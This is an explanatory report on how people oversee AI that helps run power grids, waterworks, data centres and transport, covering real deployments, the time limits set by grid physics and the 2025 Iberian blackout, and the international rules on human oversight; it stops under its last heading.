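# Human oversight of AI decisions in critical infrastructure: the common principle and the national rules

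## What AI decides in infrastructure, and what human oversight means

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can monitor an AI system, understand its output, and override or stop it in time to prevent harm. Governments and international bodies widely hold that AI needs such oversight when it helps to run critical infrastructure, meaning the power grids, waterworks, transport systems and data networks whose failure would seriously harm public health, safety or the economy. But each jurisdiction draws up its own list of critical systems, and national rules differ on what the overseer must do and who enforces those duties. Whether the rules still apply one principle depends partly on what the AI in a control room actually does.

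Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describe AI as becoming essential to managing the US energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They expect it to displace human labour gradually, leaving people fewer chances to step in while something is going wrong. Their account covers the whole country and is partly a forecast, whereas the deployments that operators have documented are narrower.

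### The layers of a control system

Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, valves, breakers and signals. Engineers often describe it with the Purdue Model, whose levels run from the sensors on the equipment up to the company's office network. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), sorts the uses of AI by these levels.

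| Level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | The devices supply data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Small computers that regulate one process | Lightweight models detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory control | Screens and software through which operators run one process or line | Models give early warning of equipment faults |
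| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems that support a whole site, including its archive of readings | Models predict maintenance needs and make recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office systems | Language models and AI agents help with workflow; other models analyse plant data and cyber threats |

A safe state is a condition that equipment can return to without causing harm, such as a controlled stop or manual operation. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal with little human involvement.

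Predictive models, which learn from past readings to estimate a value or flag anything unusual, typically work at levels 0 to 3. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are typically used at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data that the plant has exported. California ISO, the state's grid operator, is trying out a language model in this kind of supporting role, on requests for planned maintenance, according to its *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*.

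Nearly everything CISA lists at levels 2 and 3 warns or advises a person. Some operators have gone further and let AI issue commands.

### Where AI already acts

Swissgrid, which runs Switzerland's high-voltage grid, has to keep generation and consumption in balance to hold the frequency at 50 hertz. It corrects deviations with control energy, which is reserve power called up at short notice. According to Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, the company first gave its operators an advisory tool, the Optimizer. They hardly used it, partly because it took so much time, and Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to raise the usage rate. Between January and May 2025, it turned the tool into an autopilot. The Optimizer now works out which control energy the grid needs, picks the cheapest offers and activates them, while operators keep an overview and regularly check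 the results. Steiner is Swissgrid's communication manager and gives no count of errors or interventions. Great Britain's system operator, NESO, is either more cautious or just earlier in the process. Its paper *The Volta programme* describes a comparable optimiser whose planned outputs are a system architecture, a roadmap and a mock-up of the interface.

The furthest-reaching case in water is South Korean. Shin (2025), in *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, presents a system that the state water company K-water piloted at its Hwaseong plant and extended to 43 plants. Every one to five minutes it analyses live measurements and sets valve openings, chemical doses and equipment schedules across all eight treatment processes. Operators used to set the dose of coagulant, the chemical that makes dirt clump together, by hand after running a laboratory test and comparing the result with a reference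 table, which took over half an hour when the water suddenly changed. The AI sorts the incoming water into one of ten types by temperature, acidity, cloudiness and conductivity, predicts the right dose and injects it. Leaders of the American Water Works Association (AWWA) who visited Hwaseong also describe AI running the inlet valves, dosing and filtration, and notes by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government describe human involvement in the calculated doses as minimal. Shin promises "zero human error", which may be fair, but the slides give no figure for the model's own errors.

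The transport example is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A self-driving car that Uber was running hit and killed a pedestrian while a safety driver was on board to oversee it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), uses the crash to show how oversight fails. The software drove one car and did not manage traffic, so this is a looser example of infrastructure than a power grid or a waterworks.

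Data centres use AI to run both the building and the computing inside it. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google moved from a 2016 system that recommended cooling settings to one that applied them itself. Every five minutes, the newer system took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and sent the best permissible ones to the site's control system, which checked them against its own limits before acting. Such cooling systems have since become more common, although Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that the reported savings are not always comparable. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes Google's AI Operator, an agent that responds first when an online service raises an alarm. It investigates and chooses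 a remedy, which it applies on its own in minor incidents, but it waits for an engineer's approval if the operation is critical.

The Swiss and the Google cooling systems at first only made recommendations, and in both cases carrying them out wore people down. Google's operators asked whether they could have the savings without the manual step. Two success stories from the companies concerned do not establish a general trend, and nobody has counted the advisory tools that stayed advisory. Still, they show why human approval is hard to keep up once a tool makes recommendations all day.

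### Forecasts, recommendations, actions and shutdowns

A forecast estimates something, such as tomorrow's demand or when a bearing will fail. A recommendation proposes an action and leaves a person to carry it out. An automatic control action is a command that the system sends directly to the equipment. A safety shutdown returns the equipment to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit. For shutdowns, many plants use a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors and logic that acts regardless of what the main controls are doing. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) cites international technical guidance on surrounding AI-controlled equipment with safety functions that do not use AI. CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

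*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) counts any output of a decision process as a decision, including a prediction. This broad reading has some legal support, since in the SCHUFA case, which the paper cites, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision. For a control room, it is more useful to apply a narrower test and ask what happens to the equipment if nobody does anything further. By that test, an automatic control action is a decision. So is an automatic shutdown at a fixed limit, although engineers made the judgement behind it in advance, when they set the limit. A forecast is not a decision, because it changes nothing on its own, and neither is a recommendation, because the operator still has to decide.

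However, systems in the two lower categories can function like those in the upper ones. K-water's coagulant model produces a forecast, but the forecast goes straight to the dosing pump and so determines the dose. A recommendation that operators always accept has much the same effect. The EDPS therefore advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat the system as if it operated autonomously.

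### In the loop and on the loop

A system has a human in the loop if it cannot carry out a decision until a person approves it. It has a human on the loop if it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Baum and Laux compare the first arrangement to a gate and the second to a switch. If the person does nothing, the process stops at a gate but continues with a switch. Well-known scales of automation obscure this difference by placing "the computer acts if the human approves" only one step below "the human has a limited time to veto", even though human silence blocks the action in the first case and allows it in the second.

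One machine can combine both kinds of oversight. In Baum and Laux's example, an automated car asks for confirmation before changing lanes (in the loop) but picks its own route unless the driver objects (on the loop). Its emergency braking is too fast for anyone to correct, but someone can adjust beforehand how readily it brakes and revise the setting after seeing how the car behaves. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory involvement. They also recognise a delayed kind, in which a person reviews daily logs or weekly audits and can change only what the system does next.

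Sharma and Pursiainen sort the oversight of infrastructure into four modes:

- In full automation no person takes a routine part. They reserve it for routine operation and for jobs such as balancing loads within milliseconds, on condition that designers have built in safety limits and a fallback.
- With a human on the loop, the system runs under supervision, which suits predictive maintenance and steady operation.
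- With a human in the loop, nothing proceeds without approval. This is for high-consequence steps such as restoring service or reconfiguring a network.
- With a human in command, people set the goals, the safety limits and the thresholds for escalation. The mode belongs to crises, where the trade-offs call for political and legal accountability.

They expect real systems to run several modes at once or switch between them. Google's agents already do this. Papapanagiotou and colleagues explain that when AI Operator requests permission to act alone and the risk score is high, a separate control layer withholds the action and sends an engineer an approval request. They also describe a "Red Button" that engineers can use to pause every agent action in progress.

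Sharma and Pursiainen built the scheme from earlier literature and technical standards and did not test it in control rooms, so the way they match modes to tasks is a reasoned proposal. In its first mode the human role is "none", so nobody oversees the AI when it acts, and the label only makes sense if somebody sets the limits and keeps revising them. Real operations can also be hard to classify. Swissgrid's operators are on the loop, but K-water is less clear. In Shin's comparison of old and new, the operator used to check the water quality after dosing and correct the dose, and the AI now does this as well as setting the initial dose. A person may still be able to intervene, but operators are "on the loop" only if somebody is watching.

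### Oversight as correction

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. Baum and Laux argue that this means having someone who is systematically prepared and well placed to monitor a system and intervene when necessary, so as to reduce its risks substantially, rather than having a person in every decision. On their account, an overseer stands outside the normal decision process and corrects it. A person whose approval the system needs each time is part of that process and therefore part of what needs overseeing. A clerk who clicks "approve" on everything is therefore in the loop without overseeing the system, and people may be better protected by a well-prepared supervisor "on the loop", who monitors the system and can intervene.

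Part of this is true by definition, because Baum and Laux define oversight as external, which excludes approval. An engineer who studies each proposed switching operation and refuses the bad ones is surely reducing risk, and Sharma and Pursiainen count that as a mode of oversight. Baum and Laux can reply that such an engineer holds two roles at once. They allow this, but warn that taking part in the process may leave the engineer without the distance needed to criticise it. Under either definition, a rule can ensure that someone approves a decision without ensuring that they examine it.

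CISA's advice takes a middle course. When AI only makes recommendations, operators can put them through the plant's existing change-approval procedure. CISA urges caution when AI actively alters control logic, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. It suggests using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state as points where a person must step in. This puts the person in the loop at those points, while they stay on the loop the rest of the time, monitoring the system.

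### What a person needs in order to oversee

The Uber safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. According to the EDPS, US accident investigators found that the distraction kept her from acting in time and that Uber's design had not adequately ensured that she was overseeing the car. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, observe that if supervising automated vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander, the oversight is ineffective however conscientious the person. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of an illusion of human control, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to prevent it.

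Their two frameworks divide the requirements differently, but for a control room they amount to information, competence, authority, time and a working means to intervene.

An overseer needs to receive the relevant signal, notice it, and interpret it correctly, three steps that Gaube and colleagues treat separately. The first step fails when signals arrive late or are scattered across several systems. An operator who sees only the AI's own account of the plant has little to check it against, so CISA recommends training staff to use independent evidence, such as temperature and vibration sensors, voltage readings, and what they see and hear themselves.

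Sterz and colleagues treat competence as something that makes the other conditions likely to hold, rather than as a separate condition. In infrastructure it should be a condition of its own, because people can lose it. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can leave staff without the manual skills they need when the AI fails. Papapanagiotou and colleagues, writing about Google's engineers, take nearly the opposite view. They argue that trying to preserve manual skills that cannot keep up with the scale of the work is counterproductive, and that people should design the limits within which agents act. Each view may be right for its own setting. Google can often shift traffic away from a failing part of its network, but a waterworks whose dosing model has broken down needs someone who can dose by hand.

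Overseers may have the authority to override a system on paper but not in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, advisers in Poland's employment service could formally override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories. According to the EDPS, some of their managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared scrutiny from above. Incentives can also discourage intervention. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff could have stopped wrongful automated debt notices, but management rewarded them for the number they issued. This is why Sterz and colleagues also require "fitting intentions", meaning that the overseer has to want to reduce the risk. Neither case comes from infrastructure, but a shift supervisor who will have to explain an unnecessary outage is under similar pressure.

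A human overseer needs enough time to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act before the harm begins. A heavy workload reduces that time. The Polish advisers had too many cases to examine each one, and a control-room operator who receives a large number of false alarms has the same difficulty.

Finally, the means to intervene must work. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to give influence, such as a broken stop button or a default setting that makes the system ignore the person's input. In a physical plant, even a working stop button may not be enough, because stopping the AI could leave water without disinfectant, which is also dangerous. Something else must be able to run the equipment when the AI is stopped. Gamble and Gao describe how Google's cooling system switched smoothly to conventional on-site rules whenever operators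 left AI control. CISA asks operators to include the procedure for bypassing or replacing an AI system in their safety plans, so that staff know it in advance.

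## How the speed of a system limits what a person can oversee

An overseer with good information, full authority and a working stop button can still act too late. The time available depends mainly on the equipment. On a power grid it ranges from milliseconds to hours, and what a person can usefully do changes with it.

| Time available | Typical action on the grid | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
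| Milliseconds | Protection relays detect a fault and disconnect the line or machine | Choose the settings beforehand and check them afterwards |
| Seconds | Generators and batteries adjust their output to hold the frequency; if that fails, relays cut off some customers | Set the thresholds and the size of the reserves beforehand |
| Minutes | Operators reroute power around an overloaded line | Approve or reject a proposal, if it arrives early enough |
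| Hours | Operators schedule power stations and maintenance | Compare alternatives, ask questions and approve a plan |

*Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), written with grid, rail and air traffic operators, offers a way to work out whether there is time for a person to approve an action. Every decision has a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. If an overloaded line will disconnect itself in ten minutes and shifting the power elsewhere takes four, the operator has six minutes to notice the alarm, understand it and choose. On the railways, according to the paper, an accident or technical failure often calls for a decision within minutes, while rerouting trains around a temporary obstruction may allow up to a few hours.

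Minutes can be tight too. In the Czech Republic in July 2025, a broken wire took a 400-kilovolt line out of service. As ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) recounts, an unexpected drop in generation a couple of minutes later led to growing overloads. (ENTSO-E is the association of Europe's transmission system operators, the companies that run the high-voltage grids.)

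### How fast the frequency falls

The generators in conventional power stations spin in step with the grid. When one station drops out, the rotors of the others make up the shortfall from their kinetic energy and slow down, so the frequency falls. The rotors' inertia slows this fall. *Definition and Formulation of Inertia Service Incorporating Inverter-Based Resources* (2026) explains that a slower fall lets reserves act before the frequency reaches the level at which relays start load shedding, or cutting off customers.

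The initial rate of fall, in hertz per second, is

ΔP · f₀ / (2 · H · S)

where:

- ΔP is the lost power, in gigawatts (GW)
- f₀ is the normal frequency, 50 hertz in Europe
- S is the combined rating of the generators still spinning in step with the grid, in gigavolt-amperes (GVA), which can stand in for gigawatts here
- H is the inertia constant, in seconds: how long the energy stored in the rotors could supply their full rated power

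The formula follows from the energy in the rotors. At the normal frequency f₀, they hold H · S. Kinetic energy varies with the square of speed, so at frequency f they hold H · S · (f/f₀)². Differentiating this gives 2 · H · S · (f/f₀²) · df/dt, and the rotors lose energy at the rate ΔP. While f is close to f₀, f/f₀² is roughly 1/f₀, and rearranging gives the formula. *Cyber-Physical Systems on the Megawatt Scale* (2025) uses an equivalent equation with an extra term for damping, which matters little in the first moments.

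If a 50-hertz grid with a rated capacity (S) of 25 GVA and an inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds suddenly loses 1.5 GW of generation, its frequency falls at 1.5 × 50 / (2 × 4 × 25), or 0.375 hertz per second. If nothing responds, the frequency reaches 49 hertz in about 2.7 seconds.

In continental Europe, the actual threshold is 49 hertz. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017), which covers grid emergencies, requires automatic load shedding to start there with 5% of national demand and to reach 45% by 48 hertz. The starting levels are slightly lower in Great Britain (48.8 hertz), Ireland (48.85) and the Nordic countries (48.7 to 48.8), which would lengthen the time in the example to between 3.1 and 3.5 seconds. The regulation also requires grid operators to avoid any intentional delay beyond the time that the relays and circuit breakers need, which would rule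 out waiting for a person's approval.

The example describes a small grid, or one that has lost its connections to its neighbours, where such a fast change in frequency is plausible. When a link carrying 1,000 megawatts (MW) from France to Great Britain failed, instruments across the continent recorded a change of only 0.010 to 0.017 hertz per second, according to ENTSO-E's *Frequency Measurement Requirements and Usage*. In a separate study, ENTSO-E did not consider lower inertia critical for the standard 3,000 MW loss while the continental grid stays connected, but expected it to matter a great deal if the grid split. Guidelines in the Chinese province of Yunnan, cited in *Knowledge-data fusion framework for frequency security assessment in low-inertia power systems* (2025), set a warning level at 0.4 hertz per second and treat anything above 0.5 as insecure.

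Even at the rates from the French link, the frequency would change by one hertz in only one to two minutes if nothing responded. Governors, the automatic controls on generators, respond much sooner. *Measurement-Based Assessment of Decadal Inertia and Primary Frequency Response Trends* (2026), a study of the eastern US grid, estimates inertia from the first three seconds after a disturbance and assesses the governors' response by the average frequency between 20 and 52 seconds. By the time an operator has read the alarms and worked out what happened, the automatic response has largely succeeded or failed.

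### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the work of 49 experts from grid operators, regulators and regional coordination centres, attributes the April 2025 blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal to a combination of factors, mostly to do with voltage control. AI was not one of them, but the panel established the timing to the second, so the blackout is a good test of what people in a control room can do.

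Voltage depends on reactive power, which alternating-current equipment produces and absorbs. Too much reactive power raises the voltage, and operators can lower it by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. The sequence below follows the panel's briefing and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

- 12:03 to 12:22: Two bouts of oscillation cross the grid. Operators in Spain and France calm them by cutting exports and reconnecting lines. As a side effect, the voltage rises.
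- 12:32:00: The voltage starts to climb at many points in Spain.
- 12:32:57: A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it.
- 12:33:16: Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz.
- 12:33:17: A further 928 MW starts to disconnect across several provinces.
- 12:33:19: Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe.
- 12:33:21: The alternating-current lines to France disconnect.
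- 12:33:24: The last link, a direct-current line to France, cuts out.

After the voltage began to climb, the operators had 57 seconds before the Granada disconnection, 19 seconds before the next one, and one second before the third. They switched Spain's shunt reactors by hand. About 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32, and the operators had no time to connect the rest, some of which they had disconnected only minutes earlier, when the oscillations were pulling the voltage down.

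*Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) in California, counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage on the morning of the incident. In one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 reactors, connected five lines and changed two settings on the direct-current link. The software that warns operators of dangerous conditions typically updates every five to fifteen minutes, so a burst of switching can leave them with an outdated analysis of the grid. EPRI concludes that manual switching is an ineffective way to manage fast changes. The energy companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for the review, which drew on the panel's interim findings. However, the panel took a similar view in its final advice that grid operators should automate their reactors. France has already automated about half of its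 comparable equipment. In Sweden in 2022, 35 devices switched automatically in quick succession during a seven-second fault and, in EPRI's account, helped to prevent a collapse.

Automation does not always prevent a blackout. Load shedding in Spain and Portugal worked as intended but did not stop the collapse, because its designers had prepared it mainly for a shortage of generation. Bialek (2026) points out in *Iberian blackout* that it also made the overvoltage worse, since the customers it cut off had been absorbing reactive power. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, from the UK Energy Research Centre, quotes the panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would have lost synchronism "even with significantly higher inertia values". The frequency formula shows how little time people have after a sudden loss of power, but it does not explain this blackout.

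An approval button would have been useless at 12:33, but people probably could have made a difference earlier in the day, and starting another plant that morning might have helped. Bialek stresses that the voltage rise was not unexpected. Only ten conventional plants were providing continuous voltage control, few of them in the south, where much of the trouble began. A generator had become unavailable the night before and nobody had replaced it. In phone recordings that EPRI reviewed, operators discussed the shortage of suitable plants in the south and cited the market's order of dispatch as an obstacle to getting more. They also had no live view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators supplied, pv magazine reports. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the grid operator, Red Eléctrica,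 insists it "did not fail". Spain's regulator has since opened an investigation into Red Eléctrica and several power companies.

### When proposals arrive faster than people can review them

People can also run out of time when each action is slow but there are too many of them. Suppose that an AI system proposes 40 actions an hour and that a reviewer needs three minutes for each. That is 120 minutes of work every hour, which would fully occupy two reviewers. They could keep up only if the proposals came at even intervals, every review took exactly three minutes and neither reviewer took a break. In practice, they could not make up the time they lost in each lull, so the backlog would grow and the control room would need a third reviewer.

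Even then, about 44% of proposals have to wait because all three reviewers are busy, under the usual textbook assumptions of random arrivals and widely varying review times, here averaging three minutes. The average wait is 80 seconds, so a proposal takes an average of 4 minutes and 20 seconds from arrival to decision. That is fast enough for tomorrow's schedule, but longer than the whole Iberian collapse took.

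Emergencies also bunch proposals together. If 100 arrive in an hour, three reviewers can deal with 60, leaving a backlog of 40. Once proposals drop back to 40 an hour, the reviewers need another two hours to catch up. If they hurried, they would probably miss more errors.

K-water's treatment system recalculates its settings every one to five minutes, or 12 to 60 times an hour at each plant. If someone spent three minutes approving each round, the busiest plant would need three people doing nothing else. Baum, Kiener and colleagues describe the same difficulty with AI agents in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026). They say that approving every action defeats the purpose of having an agent, while reviewing only overall patterns may reveal harm too late. California's prior-approval bill partly addresses this by making an exception where approval would be disruptive.

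### What can take the place of approval

Baum and colleagues develop anticipatory involvement, which takes place before the system acts, into a full routine. People first write down the rules, the limits and the conditions under which the AI must call for help. The AI then works within those limits, and afterwards people inspect its records and revise the rules. The idea builds on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervisory control, in which a supervisor plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors, intervenes and learns from the result. The more the machine does by itself, the less a person can monitor without slowing it down, so planning and learning matter more.

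In a waterworks, the limits could be a maximum dose and a maximum change per minute. On a grid, they could be a list of lines the AI may switch and a voltage range it must stay within. A person reviews any proposal outside these limits. This also shortens the queue. If 30 of the 40 hourly proposals fall within the limits, one reviewer can check the other ten in half an hour.

However, limits protect only against the dangers that people foresaw when setting them. Spain and Portugal's load-shedding rules, set in advance, did not cover a fast rise in voltage. Baum and colleagues, writing about AI agents, would call this a failure of specification. They also describe failures of inspection, and Spain may offer an example. Some power plants had set their overvoltage protection below the required levels, so they disconnected too early. The panel now recommends routine checks after every unexpected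 disconnection, even on ordinary days, so that operators can find such settings before the settings cause serious damage.

An independent shutdown system covers some of the cases that the limits miss, and it needs no one's approval. But the Iberian blackout also shows how shutdowns can add to the problem they respond to. Generators disconnected to protect themselves from high voltage, and each then stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for those still connected. Because switching off was safe for a solar plant but dangerous for the grid, engineers have to check a proposed safe state against the whole network as well as the machine.

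Another option is to hand control to a person when the AI meets something it cannot handle. Sharma and Pursiainen would give a system more autonomy only if it can transfer control in time. They also warn that stress narrows people's attention and makes misjudgements more likely. Someone who takes over during an emergency has to understand the situation from scratch as the deadline for a decision approaches. EPRI adds that grids increasingly fail without the early signs operators learned to look for, and that training simulators do not reproduce the new behaviour well. EPRI suggests running grids with larger safety margins until tools and training improve. A handover should therefore start when the margin is shrinking, while there is still time to use it.

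Finally, people can review decisions later. European rules already require this for some emergency measures taken by humans. A grid operator that manually cuts off customers to contain an emergency must explain its reasons and the effects to the regulator within 30 days. Mussi and colleagues describe a similar arrangement that railways are exploring, in which AI reschedules trains by itself and supervisors review its performance and adjust its priorities or delay thresholds. Later review suits frequent, minor decisions, because a supervisor who spots a bad pattern can correct it before it does much harm. It is a poor safeguard against a rare disaster, because the review comes after the damage. The Iberian panel, for example, published its final report almost eleven months after the blackout.

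### When stopping the AI is dangerous

Stopping the AI can endanger a grid as well as a waterworks, because the AI may be helping to keep the grid stable. If AI-controlled batteries immediately replace 0.5 GW of the 1.5 GW lost in the earlier grid example, the shortfall is 1 GW, the frequency falls at 0.25 hertz per second, and load shedding starts after four seconds. If someone had stopped the AI, and the batteries with it, just before the loss, the time before load shedding would fall back to 2.7 seconds.

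So the designers of a stop function have to decide what the equipment should do next. There are several possibilities, each with its own risk:

- The equipment switches off. This is the obvious choice for a machine that is about to injure someone, but on a grid it can start a cascade.
- The equipment holds its last setting. European rules allow a grid operator to give a power plant a fixed output, which the plant must keep until it receives new instructions. This is safe only while conditions stay roughly the same. During the Iberian collapse, the direct-current line to France was running at constant power, a mode that the two countries' plan for damping oscillations prescribes, and it kept pushing power until it cut out.
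- A simpler controller takes over, as in Google's data centres. It may be less efficient, but it keeps the process under control without waiting for a person.
- An operator takes over, if there is enough time and someone still has the manual skills.

It also helps to give operators separate commands for blocking new actions by the AI and for stopping what it is already doing, rather than a single stop button that does both. If an AI system begins to behave oddly during a disturbance, an operator may want to prevent it from switching more lines but keep the batteries it controls running.

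The command also has to reach the system. After the Iberian blackout, voice communications failed at distribution companies and generators, which slowed the recovery. The panel recommended that grid operators and important generators have at least 24 hours of communications that do not depend on public networks. A remote stop command sent over a public network could fail in the same way when someone most needs it.

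Operators also cannot assume that a documented fallback will work. The panel wants power stations' ability to restart without outside power to be tested realistically at least every three years. In April 2025, attempts to restart the grid from local plants failed in several Spanish regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas.

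## What the international texts say

Most governments have endorsed some statement that people should oversee AI. The statements differ in their provisions, and few deal with infrastructure. Nearly all are voluntary, and the one treaty among them is not yet in force.

### The general principles

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019. The original version asked for safeguards such as a capacity for "human determination". The 2024 revision changed this to a capacity for human agency and oversight, which should also deal with misuse and with uses the designers never intended. Under the revision, people should also have the means to override, repair or safely retire an AI system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways.

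By the time of the revision, the Principles had 47 adherents, including the EU and the United States but not China. China had endorsed the vaguer 2019 wording through the G20, which drew its own AI principles from it. An OECD recommendation is a political commitment with no legal force. In the Principles, "infrastructure" means only the computing power and connections that AI needs.

The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (2021), from the UN's cultural and scientific agency UNESCO, covers many more countries. All 193 member states adopted it, including China and Russia, although the United States was outside the organisation at the time. It asks states to ensure that responsibility for an AI system can always be attributed to a person or an existing legal entity. People may cede control to AI in limited contexts, but the choice to do so must remain theirs. Where a decision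 is hard to reverse or may be a matter of life and death, a human should make the final decision.

On a power grid, that last rule would cover some decisions made too fast for anyone to approve. For example, cutting off customers to save the rest of the grid can endanger someone who depends on medical equipment at home. A grid operator could argue that people made the final determination when they set the threshold for disconnection. That seems reasonable, but the Recommendation does not settle the point because it has no separate provision on AI that runs infrastructure. It is also not binding, although member states report on how they apply it.

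The G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct (2023) is voluntary and addresses companies that develop the most advanced AI systems, not the utilities that buy them. It recommends that developers assess dangers including a system's capacity to control physical equipment and interfere with critical infrastructure. But its eleven actions concern such things as testing, security and reporting, and none of them requires a person to oversee the system's decisions.

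In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a US-proposed resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. It encourages states to promote human oversight, for example through review of automated decisions, human alternatives to them, or redress for the people they harm. The resolution is a recommendation and covers only non-military AI. Its examples of oversight suit decisions such as refusing someone a benefit better than decisions in a control room, because a later review cannot undo a blackout.

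### The meetings of 2026

In February 2026 the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi produced a declaration that 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund endorsed. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists the United States, China, Russia and Iran among the endorsers. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and does not mention human oversight or AI that controls infrastructure.

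The United States had declined to sign the previous year's summit statement. In New Delhi, the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. His government still endorsed the declaration, which it presumably could do because the declaration imposed no obligations on it.

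The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, has a more promising mandate. The UN lists among its topics the "robust human oversight" of AI systems in line with international law. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Governments and other groups sent more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue, giving developing nations equal standing* reports that human oversight ranked consistently high in these, alongside transparency and accountability. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that one of the four thematic plenaries also included it.

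According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, afterwards identified four areas where views were beginning to converge: AI's promise for development, the gaps in computing power and skills between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. Human oversight is not on the list. It may be implicit in the point about human rights, since the agenda had grouped the two together, but the four points contain nothing a utility could apply. Participants also said they were concerned that regions were governing AI in increasingly different ways, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027.

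### The Council of Europe treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024) is a treaty, so once in force it will bind the parties that ratify it. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that ratification on 15 May.

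The treaty takes effect just over three months after its fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe member states, according to the encyclopaedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the remaining four ratifications must come from countries that are, such as Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

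Even then, the treaty may not apply directly to a privately owned waterworks. It covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf, but lets each party choose how to deal with other private companies. The Dutch Treaty Database records three declarations on this. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies. The EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine will take unspecified "other appropriate measures".

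The treaty itself does not mention human oversight. Article 8 does require oversight of AI, but this means audits, review boards and supervisory authorities rather than a person who can overrule a particular output. Amoroso (2025), in *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?*, traces how the drafters took the stronger wording out:

- June 2022: The first draft gives people a right to human review when AI makes or substantially informs a decision affecting their rights. Where appropriate, they can also choose to deal with a human.
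- July 2023: The right to review has gone, but the option of dealing with a human remains.
- December 2023: That option has gone too. A passage in brackets merely recognises the importance of human review or oversight.
- Final text, 2024: Article 15 requires "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" where AI significantly affects human rights.

The drafters met behind closed doors, so their reasons are uncertain. Amoroso cites reports that the United States opposed any binding wording on human involvement, and also cites critics who believe the drafters gave way to win signatures from outside Europe. If the critics are right, the concession has brought signatures from those countries but no ratifications so far.

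Human oversight does remain in the Explanatory Report, the official commentary on the treaty. The report recommends human review of AI decisions that affect human rights, either before or after the event. Where appropriate, the system should also have built-in limits that it cannot override, and it should respond to its operator. The overseers should have the competence, training and authority they need. These recommendations cover much of what someone in a control room needs, but they don't mention enough time to act.

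The Explanatory Report's legal weight depends on the rules for interpreting treaties. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a document that the parties accept as part of a treaty's context helps determine the treaty's meaning. The report looks like such a document, since government experts helped write it and apparently nobody formally objected. But it opens with a disclaimer that it is not an authoritative interpretation, so Amoroso treats it as a supplementary aid, useful for clarifying the vague wording of Article 15. Because the report recommends human oversight with the word "should", it cannot make oversight a duty.

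### Whether human rights law already requires oversight

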